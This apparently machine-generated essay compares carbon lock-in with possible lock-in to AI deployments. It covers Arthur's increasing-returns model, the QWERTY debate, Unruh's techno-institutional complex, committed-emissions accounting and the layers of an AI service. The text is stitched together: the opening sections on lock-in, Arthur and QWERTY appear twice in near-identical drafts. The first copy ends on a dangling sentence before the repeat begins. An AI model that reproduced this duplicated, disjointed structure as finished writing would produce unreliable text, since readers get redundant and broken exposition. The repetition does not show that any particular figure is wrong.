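# Carbon lock-in and AI lock-in: how long-lived infrastructure and AI deployments become hard to reverse

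## What lock-in means and which parts of AI it applies to

Lock-in is a state in which past choices make a different path very hard or impossible to take, even if people would now prefer it. The best-studied case comes from energy. A coal plant costs a great deal to build and little to run, so its owner has good reason to keep it going for forty years or more. In that time, mines, rail lines, jobs and regulations grow up around it that favor building another. Energy researchers call this carbon lock-in, meaning lock-in that holds back cuts in carbon emissions. Companies and governments are now building data centers for artificial intelligence and rearranging their work around it, and some researchers expect AI to become entrenched in the same way. An open question is whether AI lock-in is shallower than carbon lock-in (easier to reverse), faster to set, or both. The setting time is the time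 from first deployment until reversal becomes hard. The answer may differ between a data center, a particular AI model and a society's general habit of using AI, so it matters which of them a claim about AI lock-in concerns.

### Path dependence and the QWERTY keyboard

Lock-in arises from path dependence, the tendency of early choices to reinforce themselves, so that later options depend on the order of events. The economists Brian Arthur and Paul David developed the idea in the 1980s.

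Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, supposed that two technologies compete for buyers and that each improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each also gets a bonus from a technology for every earlier adopter of that technology. For illustration, suppose the preference is worth 10 units and each earlier adopter adds 1. While A and B are roughly level, buyers follow their own preferences, and A's lead rises and falls at random. If the lead reaches 11, even buyers who prefer B get more from A. Every newcomer then buys A, and the lead grows with each sale.

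In general, A takes the market when its lead exceeds g/r, where g is the strength of the natural preference and r is the bonus per adopter. In the example, one side needs a lead of 11, which takes an average of 11 squared, or 121, buyers if their preferences arrive like coin tosses. Doubling the bonus cuts the necessary lead to 6 and the average wait to 36 buyers, so stronger returns bring lock-in much sooner. The winner need not be the better technology. The same buyers arriving in a different order can settle the market on B, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* also notes. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo the result. In the example, when A is 50 adopters ahead, a buyer who likes B is still 40 units better off with A. A subsidy for B would have to exceed 40, and the required amount rises with every further sale of A.

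*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the famous historical case of lock-in to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms of his machine jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the clashes. Remington's mechanics finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs that avoided the jamming altogether soon appeared. One rival keyboard had ten letters on its home row that are enough to spell over 70 percent of English words.

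Touch typing, which came in late in the 1880s, led to QWERTY's dominance because its inventors fitted it to Remington's keyboard. Typists then had reason to learn the layout most offices owned, which gave offices more reason to buy it. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, and over the following decade the main makers of rival machines began to offer it as an option. David identified three causes of this lock-in: technical interrelatedness (machine and typist have to match), economies of scale (a typing system gets cheaper to use as it spreads) and the near-irreversibility of the investment in a typist's skill. He also noted that the cost of converting machines was falling while the cost of converting typists was rising, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the people. The same asymmetry between equipment and habit comes up with AI.

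David thought the industry had standardized on "the wrong system". His evidence was that users of the rival Dvorak layout held most speed-typing records, that Apple advertised Dvorak as 20 to 40 percent faster, and that U.S. Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that retraining a group of typists would pay for itself within ten days. None of this evidence came from tests David ran himself, and Apple's advertisement is weak evidence.

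The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the accuracy and the relevance of the QWERTY story in a series of articles, which Lewin (2001) reviewed in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*. Their broader objection is that many supposed cases of lock-in are not inefficient. People may keep an old technology because the new one is not better by enough to justify switching. According to the notebook page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, users have reason to stay unless the discounted value of what they would gain exceeds the switching cost, which is the money, time and lost output they bear in moving. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, added historical support for the objection, finding that QWERTY and its French and German relatives were highly efficient adaptations to the needs and technical problems of their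 users.

In the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) claimed only a "potential" inefficiency. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David (1997) rejected Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme for classifying path dependence, arguing that it was of limited use to historians and misleading for policy. He added that path-dependent processes vary and that not all of them lock in.

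I think the objection bites unevenly on the two subjects compared here.

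## What lock-in means and which parts of AI it applies to

Lock-in means that past choices make a different path hard or impossible to take, even if people would now prefer it. The best-studied case comes from energy. A coal plant costs a lot to build and little to run, so its owner has good reason to run it for forty years or more. Over that time, mines, rail lines, jobs and regulations grow up around it that favor building another. Energy researchers call this carbon lock-in because it holds back cuts in carbon emissions. Companies and governments are now building data centers for artificial intelligence and reorganizing their work around it, and some researchers expect AI to become entrenched in the same way. AI lock-in could differ from carbon lock-in in two ways. It could be shallower, meaning easier to reverse, and it could have a shorter setting time, which is the time from first deployment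 until reversal becomes hard. Both may differ between a data center, a particular AI model and a society's general habit of using AI, so it matters which of them a claim about AI lock-in concerns.

### Path dependence and the QWERTY keyboard

Lock-in arises from path dependence, the tendency of early choices to reinforce themselves, so that later options depend on the order of events. The economists Brian Arthur and Paul David developed the idea in the 1980s.

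In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) models two technologies that compete for buyers and improve as more people adopt them, a condition economists call increasing returns. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, half preferring technology A and half preferring B. As an invented example, suppose a buyer's preference is worth 10 units and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. While A and B have similar numbers of adopters, buyers follow their own preferences and A's lead rises and falls at random. If A's lead happens to reach 11, even buyers who prefer B get more from A, so every later buyer chooses A and its lead keeps growing.

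In general, A takes the market when its lead exceeds g/r, where g is the strength of the natural preference and r is the bonus per adopter. In the example, that means a lead of 11. If arrivals are like coin tosses, one side or the other gets that far ahead after an average of 11 squared, or 121, buyers. Doubling the bonus cuts the necessary lead to 6 and the average wait to 36 buyers, so stronger returns cause lock-in much sooner. The winner need not be the better technology. The same buyers arriving in a different order can settle the market on B, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* also points out. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo the result. When A is 50 adopters ahead, a buyer who likes B is still 40 units better off with A. A subsidy for B would have to exceed 40 to change that buyer's choice, and the amount rises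 with every further sale of A.

The typewriter keyboard is the famous historical case of lock-in. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms of his machine jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. Remington's mechanics nearly finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs that avoided the jamming soon appeared. One rival keyboard had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

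Touch typing tipped the industry toward QWERTY. It was introduced late in the 1880s and was designed from the start for Remington's keyboard. Offices then had reason to buy the layout most typists knew, which gave more typists reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, and over the following decade the main makers of rival machines began to offer it as an option. David named three features behind this lock-in: technical interrelatedness (machine and typist have to match), economies of scale (a typing system gets cheaper to use as it spreads) and the near-irreversibility of the investment in a typist's skill. He also noted that the cost of converting machines was falling while the cost of converting typists was rising, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists' existing skills.

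David thought the industry had standardized on "the wrong system". His evidence was that users of the rival Dvorak layout held most speed-typing records, that Apple advertised Dvorak as 20 to 40 percent faster, and that U.S. Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that retraining a group of typists would pay for itself within ten days. He did not test the layouts himself, and Apple's advertisement is weak evidence.

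The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the accuracy and the relevance of the QWERTY story in a series of articles, which Lewin (2001) discussed in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*. Their broader objection is that many supposed cases of lock-in are not inefficient, because people may keep an old technology when the new one is not enough better to justify switching. According to the notebook page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, users have reason to keep the old technology unless the discounted value of what they would gain exceeds the switching cost, which is the money, time and output they would lose by moving. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, added historical support for the objection, finding that QWERTY and its international variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs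 and technical problems.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had claimed only a "potential" inefficiency. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, rejected Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme for classifying path dependence, calling it of limited use to historians and misleading for policy.

The objection is stronger for AI than for carbon. The owner of a coal plant does not pay for the climate damage it does, so keeping it running is no evidence that everyone is better off that way. Apart from emissions, a firm that uses AI bears most of the costs and gets most of the benefits. If it never gives up the tool, the tool may simply be good. Showing lock-in therefore requires evidence that users would prefer to leave but find it too costly, and heavy use alone does not show that.

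### Carbon lock-in and its three types

Gregory Unruh coined the term carbon lock-in in his 1999 doctoral thesis. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) used it to explain why equipment that would cut both emissions and costs spread slowly, even as engineers kept finding more of it. For example, in 1980 the UK Department of Energy found cost-effective ways to lower the country's energy intensity by 20 percent. Ten years later, after those savings had been made, a second study found ways to lower it by another 20 percent.

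Unruh answered that fossil-fuel technologies had developed together with the companies, agencies and laws that build, run and regulate them. He called this combination a techno-institutional complex. He took four sources of increasing returns from Arthur: fixed costs spread over more units, skill that accumulates with production, growing confidence among buyers that a technology will last, and networks that gain value as they gain users. The gasoline car is an example. In 1885 it looked like the least promising replacement for the horse, noisier and more dangerous than steam or electric vehicles. But gasoline was a cheap by-product of kerosene production, and a gasoline car's win in an 1895 race led the carmaker Olds to switch to gasoline. Mass production, falling prices, roads and service stations then made gasoline cars dominant. Unruh did not consider lock-in permanent, but Unruh (2002)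 argued that escaping it may take a push from outside the system.

*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research that followed and sorted carbon lock-in into three types. Infrastructural and technological lock-in comes from long-lived equipment with large sunk costs. It is the easiest type to measure, using committed emissions (the future CO2 that existing equipment will emit if it runs for its expected life) and four other measures, including the equipment's lifetime and the cost of replacing it early. Institutional lock-in comes from laws, regulators and political bargains. Unlike the other types, it is usually intentional, because powerful actors write rules to protect their position. Behavioral lock-in comes from habits and social norms. In one study, drivers who received a free one-month bus pass were still riding the bus more a month after the pass ran out,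 though Seto and colleagues doubt that such effects last.

The types of lock-in reinforce one another. Carmakers lobbied for highways, highways made suburbs possible, and people who live in suburbs need cars and vote for policies that favor driving. Seto and colleagues also argue that lock-in is neutral in itself and bad only when it holds back changes that people want. Germany's support for wind and solar power reinforced itself in the same way. A law that guaranteed payments to producers drew in investors, the new industry lobbied for the law, and investment sped up after the older power companies tried and failed to overturn it. A small effort can change the outcome early on, but once the types have reinforced one another, a reformer has to work on most of them at once.

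### The layers of an AI deployment

A hospital might use AI to draft discharge letters. When a doctor presses a button in the records software, the software sends the patient's notes and written instructions to a data center. Specialized chips there run an AI model and return a draft, which the doctor corrects and signs. From bottom to top, the layers of this service are the building and its power supply, the chips, the trained model, and the software and working routines around it. The top layer is the wider reliance on AI, which the hospital shares with everyone else who has reorganized work in a similar way.

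A data center's building and power supply are subject to infrastructural lock-in, since money spent on walls, cooling and grid connections is hard to recover. Where the electricity comes from a gas plant, AI adds to carbon lock-in as well as resembling it. An oil and gas expert interviewed for *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) had already seen companies seek direct gas connections for data centers.

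Data center chips are also infrastructure, but they are short-lived, more like phones than like the walls of a building. Seto and colleagues point out that a building's site and orientation last longest, its walls less long, and its boilers and air conditioners only briefly. They also note that people replace phones and computers well before the technology is obsolete, because sellers give them reasons to upgrade.

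A trained model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, which its developer has adjusted by running the model on large amounts of data. It does not wear out, and the same chips can run many models. Seto and colleagues' scheme would class it as technology, but it involves little of the sunk investment in physical equipment that makes a power plant hard to abandon. The closest comparison in the older literature is the typewriter of the 1890s, which a manufacturer could cheaply refit with a different keyboard.

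The software and routines correspond to the typists. They include the instructions that staff have tuned to one model, the links to the hospital's records, the tests and approvals, the contract, and the doctor's sense of which errors to look for. This layer is behavioral because it depends on habit, and partly institutional because it depends on contracts and approval rules. Much of the switching cost probably comes from this layer rather than from the model itself.

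Wider reliance on AI is both behavioral and institutional. If hospitals stop hiring people who can write the letters, and set staffing and budgets accordingly, no single hospital can easily restore the old arrangement. A data center's owner can close it and a model's developer can withdraw it, but nobody has the same power over reliance as a whole. David's remark that the typing system was "nobody's design" fits this layer best.

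Schön and colleagues divide AI lock-in differently in an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society. Alongside material lock-in, they describe a cognitive and institutional kind, in which the prevailing method (very large models, vast data, specialized chips) shapes standards, teaching and research priorities until alternatives seem eccentric. They add a "governance lock-in", in which rules that cover only AI's direct environmental effects leave developers no incentive to build something fundamentally different. Their evidence is a literature review and six interviews, which they offer as illustration, so the categories are more useful for identifying possible lock-in than for judging how strong it is.

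### Turnover and exit

Turnover, which means replacing a unit with another of the same kind, is easy to confuse with exit, which means giving up that kind altogether. A utility that shuts an old coal plant and opens a new one has turned over its equipment but remains in coal, with decades of further emissions to come. Likewise, a company that replaces an AI model with its successor is still using AI. *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Robbins and van Wynsberghe, 2022) describes how people's behavior changed so sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic that many machine-learning models became useless. The remedy was to build new models, so the episode doesn't show whether anyone was ready to do without them.

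People can keep replacing the parts of a system indefinitely and still be unable to leave the system. The economic-history article *Path Dependence* describes how a railway gauge, the distance between the rails, outlives every piece of equipment that uses it, because each new line or wagon has to fit the existing ones. The QWERTY keyboard layout likewise outlived the typewriter. Frequent replacement of AI models is therefore good evidence that lock-in to any one model is shallow, but it is not evidence about reliance on AI. It could even deepen that reliance, since each better model gives users one less reason to stop using AI.

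Fossil fuel equipment is replaced slowly, and switching away from it is cheapest at the end of a plant's life, when the owner has to spend money on something anyway. AI users get such opportunities far more often, but a new model usually fits into their existing routines, and they never have to decide again whether to use AI for the task.

### AI as infrastructure

Robbins and van Wynsberghe, two ethicists then at the University of Bonn, made the first sustained attempt to apply the idea of carbon lock-in to AI, some months before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. They argued that AI was becoming infrastructure itself, no longer merely a tool for improving it. They applied four of the nine properties of infrastructure listed by the scholar Susan Leigh Star: AI sits inside other technologies, people use it without noticing it, they notice it when it fails, and engineers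 build it on top of older systems whose limits it inherits. Their example of dependence was the Facebook outage of 2021, which left many businesses in Ghana unable to function. This is a better example of dependence on a platform than of dependence on AI, because the outage would have stopped the same businesses even if Facebook had used no machine learning.

They then reasoned that a society which depends on AI also commits itself to what AI physically requires, including mining, chip manufacture, sensors, data traffic, the computing that trains and runs models, and the disposal of worn-out hardware. Even attempts to make AI more explainable can add to these requirements, since some need additional models. They wrote that before creating any model, developers should ask whether it justifies an environmental impact "that we will be locked into for decades".

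Robbins and van Wynsberghe's article contains no data of its own on how fast dependence on AI sets in, how long it lasts or what it would cost to undo. Its best-known number, 626,000 pounds of CO2 for creating a large model, comes from earlier work, and they caution that the true figure may be far lower in a given case. They say nobody knows how environmentally sustainable AI is, and they give this as the reason to hold back before dependence forms.

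The article's time scale of "decades" is harder to defend, at least for models. In its own pandemic example, models failed within months when conditions changed. Decades of lock-in are plausible for a building and its power supply, and possible for reliance on AI in general, but the article does not separate these from the model and gives no source or calculation for the time scale.

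## How carbon lock-in is measured

Researchers measure carbon lock-in mainly by estimating committed emissions, the CO2 that existing equipment is expected to emit over the rest of its life, and the cost of replacing that equipment early. The cost indicates how hard the lock-in would be to reverse. Equipment can rank high on one measure and low on the other. A coal plant will emit a great deal of CO2 but is fairly cheap to replace per tonne avoided, whereas a car will emit far less but is expensive to replace per tonne.

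### Commitment accounting

Governments usually report the CO2 their countries emit each year. A coal plant that opens in December barely changes that year's figure, even though the plant may run for forty years. Commitment accounting instead assigns all of a plant's expected lifetime emissions to the year it opens.

*Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions* (Davis and Socolow, 2014) explains the method with a device that emits one unit of CO2 a year for five years. Ordinary accounts record one unit in each of those years. Commitment accounting records all five units in the first year, then moves one unit a year from the remaining commitment to the realized commitment. If the owner shuts down the device after four years, the remaining commitment drops to zero and the total to four units. Each year the device runs past its fifth adds one unit to the total. Committed emissions are therefore a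 forecast that needs regular correction, and Davis and Socolow stressed that "committed" does not mean inevitable.

The forecast for a power plant is its capacity multiplied by the hours it runs each year, the CO2 it emits per unit of electricity, and its remaining years of life. Coal plants built between 2000 and 2012 produced on average 44 percent of what they would have produced at full power all year, a share called the capacity factor. At that rate, a new 1-gigawatt (GW) coal plant runs for the equivalent of about 3,850 of the year's 8,760 hours at full power and generates about 3.85 million megawatt-hours (MWh). Each MWh releases 1,090 kg of CO2, so the plant emits 4.2 million tonnes a year, or about 168 million tonnes over forty years. Davis and Socolow's figure is 167 million, and the small difference is probably rounding. If the plant were already fifteen years old, its remaining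 commitment would be 25 years of emissions, or about 105 million tonnes.

A gas plant of the same size commits about half as much CO2, 83 million tonnes in Davis and Socolow's calculation, because it emits about 60 percent as much per MWh as the coal plant and runs for about 80 percent as many hours. Dividing a billion tonnes (a gigatonne, or Gt) by each plant's total gives about 1 Gt of committed CO2 for every 6 GW of new coal or 12 GW of new gas, a ratio that Seto and colleagues repeat in their review.

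Later data support the coal ratio better than the gas one. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, counted 579 GW of proposed coal plants at the end of 2018 and calculated that they would emit 97 Gt, as the ratio predicts. For the 583 GW of proposed gas plants they counted, the ratio predicts about 49 Gt, but their total for gas, oil and other fuels was 91 Gt, and the 40 GW of proposed oil plants is too little to explain the difference. They probably assumed that new gas plants would run for more hours than Davis and Socolow's average.

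The weak point of any such shortcut is its assumption about how many hours plants run. *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026) cites Global Energy Monitor's annual report, which found that the world added nearly 100 GW of coal plants that year. By the ratio, those plants commit the world to more than 16 Gt. But coal capacity grew by 3.5 percent in 2025 while coal generation fell by 0.6 percent, according to the IET's *Worldwide growth in coal plants continued in 2025 despite lower generation*, so the average plant ran about 4 percent less. If the new plants run at 30 percent of capacity instead of 44 percent, they commit about 11 Gt.

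### Estimates of the total

In *Future CO2 emissions and climate change from existing energy infrastructure* (2010), Steven Davis and two colleagues estimated how much CO2 the world's existing energy infrastructure would emit. They assessed the ages of power plants, road vehicles, and industrial and commercial equipment, and assumed that each would run for its expected life. The total was 496 Gt of CO2, nearly half of it from power plants.

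Davis and Socolow then followed the power plants through time. They put the remaining commitment at 307 Gt in 2012, compared with 224 Gt for 2009 in the earlier study, though part of the increase comes from assuming slightly longer lives. The commitment had not fallen in any year since 1950, and it had grown by about 4 percent a year since 2000. The plants that opened in 2012 would emit about 19 Gt over their lives, more than the 14 Gt that all the world's fossil-fuel power plants emitted that year. Pfeifer, Hepburn and colleagues (2018), in *Committed emissions from existing and planned power plants and asset stranding*, found a similar commitment of about 300 Gt, while the average scenario that limits warming to between 1.5°C and 2°C allows only about 240 Gt.

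Tong and colleagues estimated committed emissions across every sector, using records of individual power plants, Chinese cement kilns and blast furnaces, and vehicle sales in 40 major countries and regions. They calculated that the equipment existing in 2018 would emit 658 Gt if owners ran it as they had in the past, and that proposed power plants would add 188 Gt if companies built them all, for a total of 846 Gt. Only the 658 Gt is directly comparable with the 2010 figure of 496 Gt, so the commitment grew by about a third in roughly nine years.

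Electricity accounted for 358 Gt of the 658 Gt of committed emissions, industry for 162 Gt and transport for 64 Gt. Industry and road transport each emit roughly 6 Gt a year, but vehicles commit far less because they last about a third as long as industrial equipment. China accounted for 41 percent of the total because its equipment was young. The average coal plant was 11 years old in China and 40 in the United States. With an assumed life of 40 years, the average Chinese plant had 29 years of emissions left and the average American plant had almost none.

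The 188 Gt from proposed plants is less certain than the other figures. Two studies that used 2016 data put committed emissions from proposed coal plants at about 150 and 210 Gt. Two years later, Tong and colleagues found only about 100 Gt, largely because developers had cancelled many projects in the meantime.

No newer global estimate for all sectors seems to have replaced this one. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, relied on Tong and colleagues and a 2018 study of coal plants for the chart of committed emissions in its latest full assessment.

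The remaining carbon budget, the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming reaches a given limit, has kept shrinking. In 2019 Tong and colleagues compared their estimate of 658 Gt with a budget of 420 to 580 Gt for 1.5°C. Staying within that budget would have meant building nothing new that emits CO2 and running existing power plants and factories for less than 25 years or at less than 30 percent of capacity. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) and Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) both give the remaining budget as 150 Gt, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. A year earlier, UC Davis' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* gave it as 170 Gt. The world is on course to emit about 43 Gt in 2026, so a drop of only 20 Gt suggests that scientists also revised the budget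 itself.

Comparing 846 Gt with 150 Gt exaggerates the gap, because the two figures are eight years apart and much of the equipment Tong and colleagues counted has since emitted part of its commitment. Fossil emissions have been at most about 38 Gt a year since 2018, or roughly 305 Gt over eight years. Even if all of that had come from equipment that already existed in 2018, about 350 Gt of its 658 Gt commitment would remain, more than twice the budget. This estimate leaves out everything companies have built since 2018 and assumes that owners run the old equipment as they always have.

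Smith and colleagues (2019) were more hopeful in *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5 °C warming*. They estimated a similar commitment of 715 Gt but argued that steep cuts in other causes of warming could still keep the world within the limit. The budget was several times larger then. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported. The outcome for higher limits is still open, and Tong and colleagues found that the eventual overshoot depends largely on equipment not yet built.

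### The assumed lifetime

Every estimate of committed emissions depends on how long equipment is expected to last. Davis and Socolow recalculated the 2012 commitment for the same power plants using five different lifetimes. They also calculated how wrong each assumption would have been for the past, adding emissions for plants that ran longer than assumed and subtracting emissions for plants that closed sooner.

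| Assumed lifetime | Remaining commitment in 2012 (Gt) | Correction for plants that ran longer (Gt) | Correction for plants that closed sooner (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 98 | 98.3 | 0.6 |
| 30 years | 192 | 42.9 | 2.5 |
| 40 years | 307 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| 50 years | 439 | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| 60 years | 578 | 0.2 | 23.4 |

Doubling the assumed plant lifetime from 20 to 40 years triples the estimate of future emissions. A plant that was 15 years old in 2012 has 5 years left if plants last 20 years, 25 if they last 40, and 45 if they last 60. Plants older than the assumed lifetime add nothing to the estimate, because the method assumes they close immediately. If they ran for five more years, the 40-year estimate would grow by 7 Gt.

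The corrections show that twenty years is much too short. They help little in choosing among the longer lifetimes, because the two corrections add up to about 20 Gt for forty years, 17 Gt for fifty and 24 Gt for sixty, while the remaining commitments for those lifetimes range from 307 to 578 Gt. Past closures suggest a lifetime under forty years. Among 5,841 retired generators, the median age at closure was 37 years for gas, 35 for oil and 32 for coal. Those medians probably understate the true lifetime, because they leave out old plants that were still running. Forty years is a reasonable middle value, but the evidence allows a wide range around it.

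Past lifetimes may also be a poor guide, since owners usually close a plant because repairs, fuel and competition have made it unprofitable, and seldom because it has worn out. A forecast of a plant's life is therefore partly a forecast of prices and policy, which a government would change to reduce emissions. Tong and colleagues found that adding five years to the life of power plants and factories adds roughly 70 to 100 Gt to the total, and that running them at 55 percent of capacity instead of 46 percent adds about as much. Across their full range of lifetimes and running hours, the 658 Gt estimate varies from 226 Gt to 1,479 Gt. They thought the shortest lifetimes and lowest running hours were probably too low for owners to recover their costs.

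Committed emissions also leave out the cost of changing course. Two plants with the same committed emissions can differ greatly in how much their owners would lose by closing them.

### Four measures of carbon lock-in

*Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson et al., 2015) proposed measuring carbon lock-in in four ways at once, so planners could see which kinds of equipment to avoid building.

The simplest measure of carbon lock-in is the equipment's lifetime, because owners of longer-lived equipment have fewer chances to replace it with something cleaner. Average lifetimes are not enough on their own, though, because a carbon price could make owners retire equipment early.

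Erickson and colleagues then measured over-committed emissions, meaning the lifetime emissions of new equipment beyond what a climate target allows. For example, a country that builds two identical coal plants a year when a low-carbon path includes only one over-commits one plant's lifetime emissions each year, or about 168 million tonnes for a 1 GW plant. They made this comparison for equipment installed worldwide between 2015 and 2030, using one International Energy Agency scenario that continued existing trends and another that limited warming to 2°C.

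The unlocking cost is the carbon price at which replacing something before the end of its life becomes cheaper than continuing to use it. The owner of an existing plant has already spent the money to build it, so the owner compares only its running costs with the full cost of a replacement, including construction. Suppose an old coal plant costs $30 per MWh to run and a new wind farm costs $63 per MWh in total. Without a carbon price, the owner will keep burning coal. Each MWh of coal power releases 1.09 tonnes of CO2, so a carbon price of about $30 a tonne closes the $33 gap. At that price, the owner of a 1 GW plant would pay about $126 million a year.

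The fourth measure is a rough proxy for the techno-institutional effects that Unruh described, such as lobbying, subsidies, habits and research devoted to the established technology. Erickson and colleagues assumed that these effects grow with a technology's scale, so they divided its 2030 market share in the high-carbon scenario by its share in the low-carbon one. Coal power scored 1.9, with shares of 44 and 23 percent. Two industries with the same score could have very different political influence. The score also adds little independent evidence, because it comes from the same two scenarios as the over-committed emissions. Erickson and colleagues suggested that local studies could use research spending, campaign contributions and jobs instead.

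The study found that coal power was one of the greatest risks. Coal plants last about 45 years on average and accounted for 200 of the 270 Gt of over-committed emissions. Unlocking them would take an average carbon price of about $30 a tonne, which is lower than for most technologies but higher than most countries charged at the time. Gas plants accounted for 25 Gt and needed only about $20 a tonne, presumably because gas costs more to burn, so a smaller increase in running costs would make replacing the plants worthwhile. Owners might not have to close gas plants at all, since they could run them only during peak demand. The gas result is among the most uncertain because it depends on gas prices and on how much gas a low-carbon future would use.

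Seto and colleagues cite this study but write that coal can require a carbon price of up to $100 a tonne. The figures are compatible if $30 is the average and $100 is the upper end of a range, but Seto and colleagues do not explain the difference. Both figures depend on forecasts. Erickson and colleagues assumed that wind power would get cheaper for 20 years before replacing a coal plant with a 40-year life, so their price is for closing the plant about halfway through its life. If wind costs fall faster than they expected, the price is lower.

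Their results also depend on where construction is happening. Coal plants in Asia made up the largest share of over-committed emissions because Asian countries were still building their power systems. Erickson and colleagues warned against treating this share as a measure of responsibility. Even if China had kept building 1 GW of coal power every two weeks, it would have needed more than a century to match American consumption per person.

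### Why cars are hard to retire early

Tong and colleagues assume that a car lasts 15 years and a power plant 40. Yet Erickson and colleagues found that retiring gasoline and diesel cars early would require a carbon price of more than $1,000 a tonne, over thirty times the average for coal.

An example with made-up prices shows why. Suppose a gasoline car travels 12,000 miles a year and burns 400 gallons of fuel, which release about 4.1 tonnes of CO2. Halfway through the car's life, its owner considers scrapping it for an electric car that costs $40,000, or about $5,260 a year over 15 years at the 10 percent discount rate that Erickson and colleagues used. If gasoline costs $1,200 a year and electricity would cost $540, switching saves $660 a year. The owner is still $4,600 a year worse off, or about $1,100 for each tonne of CO2 avoided.

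If the owner waits until the old car wears out, they have to buy a new one anyway, so the only extra expense is the difference in price between the two new cars. If the electric car costs $5,000 more, the extra comes to about $660 a year. The fuel saving covers that, so the carbon price needed is close to zero. Erickson and colleagues likewise concluded that buying a highly efficient car in the first place costs far less than replacing an inefficient one early.

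The price is high partly because they assumed that a replacement technology gets cheaper for half the lifetime of whatever it replaces. Wind power therefore had about two decades to get cheaper before it replaced a coal plant, while replacements for cars had only seven or eight years.

Still, a different calculation by Tong and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They estimated that the world's CO2-emitting equipment was worth about $22 trillion. Power plants and factories made up less than a quarter of that value but more than three quarters of committed emissions, while vehicles and other transport equipment made up about two thirds of the value and less than a tenth of the emissions. By these figures, retiring all power and industrial equipment at once would destroy about $10 of value per tonne of CO2 avoided, compared with about $230 for all transport equipment. Neither amount includes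 the cost of replacing the equipment.

Equipment becomes a stranded asset when it is retired before it has repaid its cost or earned its expected profit, and its owner bears the loss. Seto and colleagues distinguish these two losses. If a plant closes while its owner is still paying off construction, part of the investment is stranded. If it closes later, the owner has recovered the investment and loses only future profits. Timing also affects which owners resist closure, because an owner with debts to repay has more to lose than one whose plant has already paid for itself.

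Because cars have short lives, cheap opportunities to switch come around often, and each car's emissions end fairly soon if its owner takes one. But a short life does not prove that reversal is easy. Similarly, the short working lives of AI models do not show what it would cost a user to leave one early.

### Grids, buildings and streets

Some of the most durable infrastructure emits no CO2 itself. Pipelines, refineries and gasoline stations serve only fossil fuels, and Seto and colleagues call this dependence on a single use asset specificity, a term from economics. A refinery's owner therefore has reason to support policies that keep people buying oil. Electricity grids are less specific because they can carry wind power as well as coal power. Gas grids are harder to adapt, and the furnaces and boilers connected to them are another reason to keep them.

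Nobody had worked out how much supporting infrastructure adds to carbon lock-in when Seto and colleagues wrote their review. They suggested valuing this infrastructure by its replacement cost per unit of fuel burned. Estimates for single projects vary widely, and those for the proposed Keystone XL oil pipeline ranged from no extra emissions to 110 million tonnes a year. The estimate depends on whether the oil would have reached buyers by another route, which nobody can observe.

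Buildings lock in demand for energy, whatever its source. The walls, roof, windows and orientation of a house largely determine how much heat it loses. Even in the coldest climates, a good enough shell can make a heating system almost unnecessary, because people and appliances provide most of the warmth. Design can't reduce the need for cooling as much. Shade and insulation help, but above a certain outdoor temperature even the best shell needs air conditioning, which uses some of its energy to remove moisture from the air.

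Buildings typically stand for 20 to 30 years in places like China and for more than 100 years in Australia and New Zealand. Owners can improve a building's shell when they renovate, but major renovations happen only about every 20 years in the United States and every 40 years in Europe. A builder who leaves out insulation may therefore lock in a home's higher heating demand for decades, even though insulation is cheap to add during construction.

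Street layouts last even longer, in some cities for hundreds or even thousands of years. The size of city blocks and the distance between homes, shops and workplaces affect how far people travel and whether they can walk or take a bus. Cities usually grow a piece at a time, so each new district must connect to existing streets, and planners can rarely start again. Seto and colleagues cite a 2011 estimate that travel on existing roads between existing buildings would add substantially to committed emissions, even if governments pushed hard to clean up transport.

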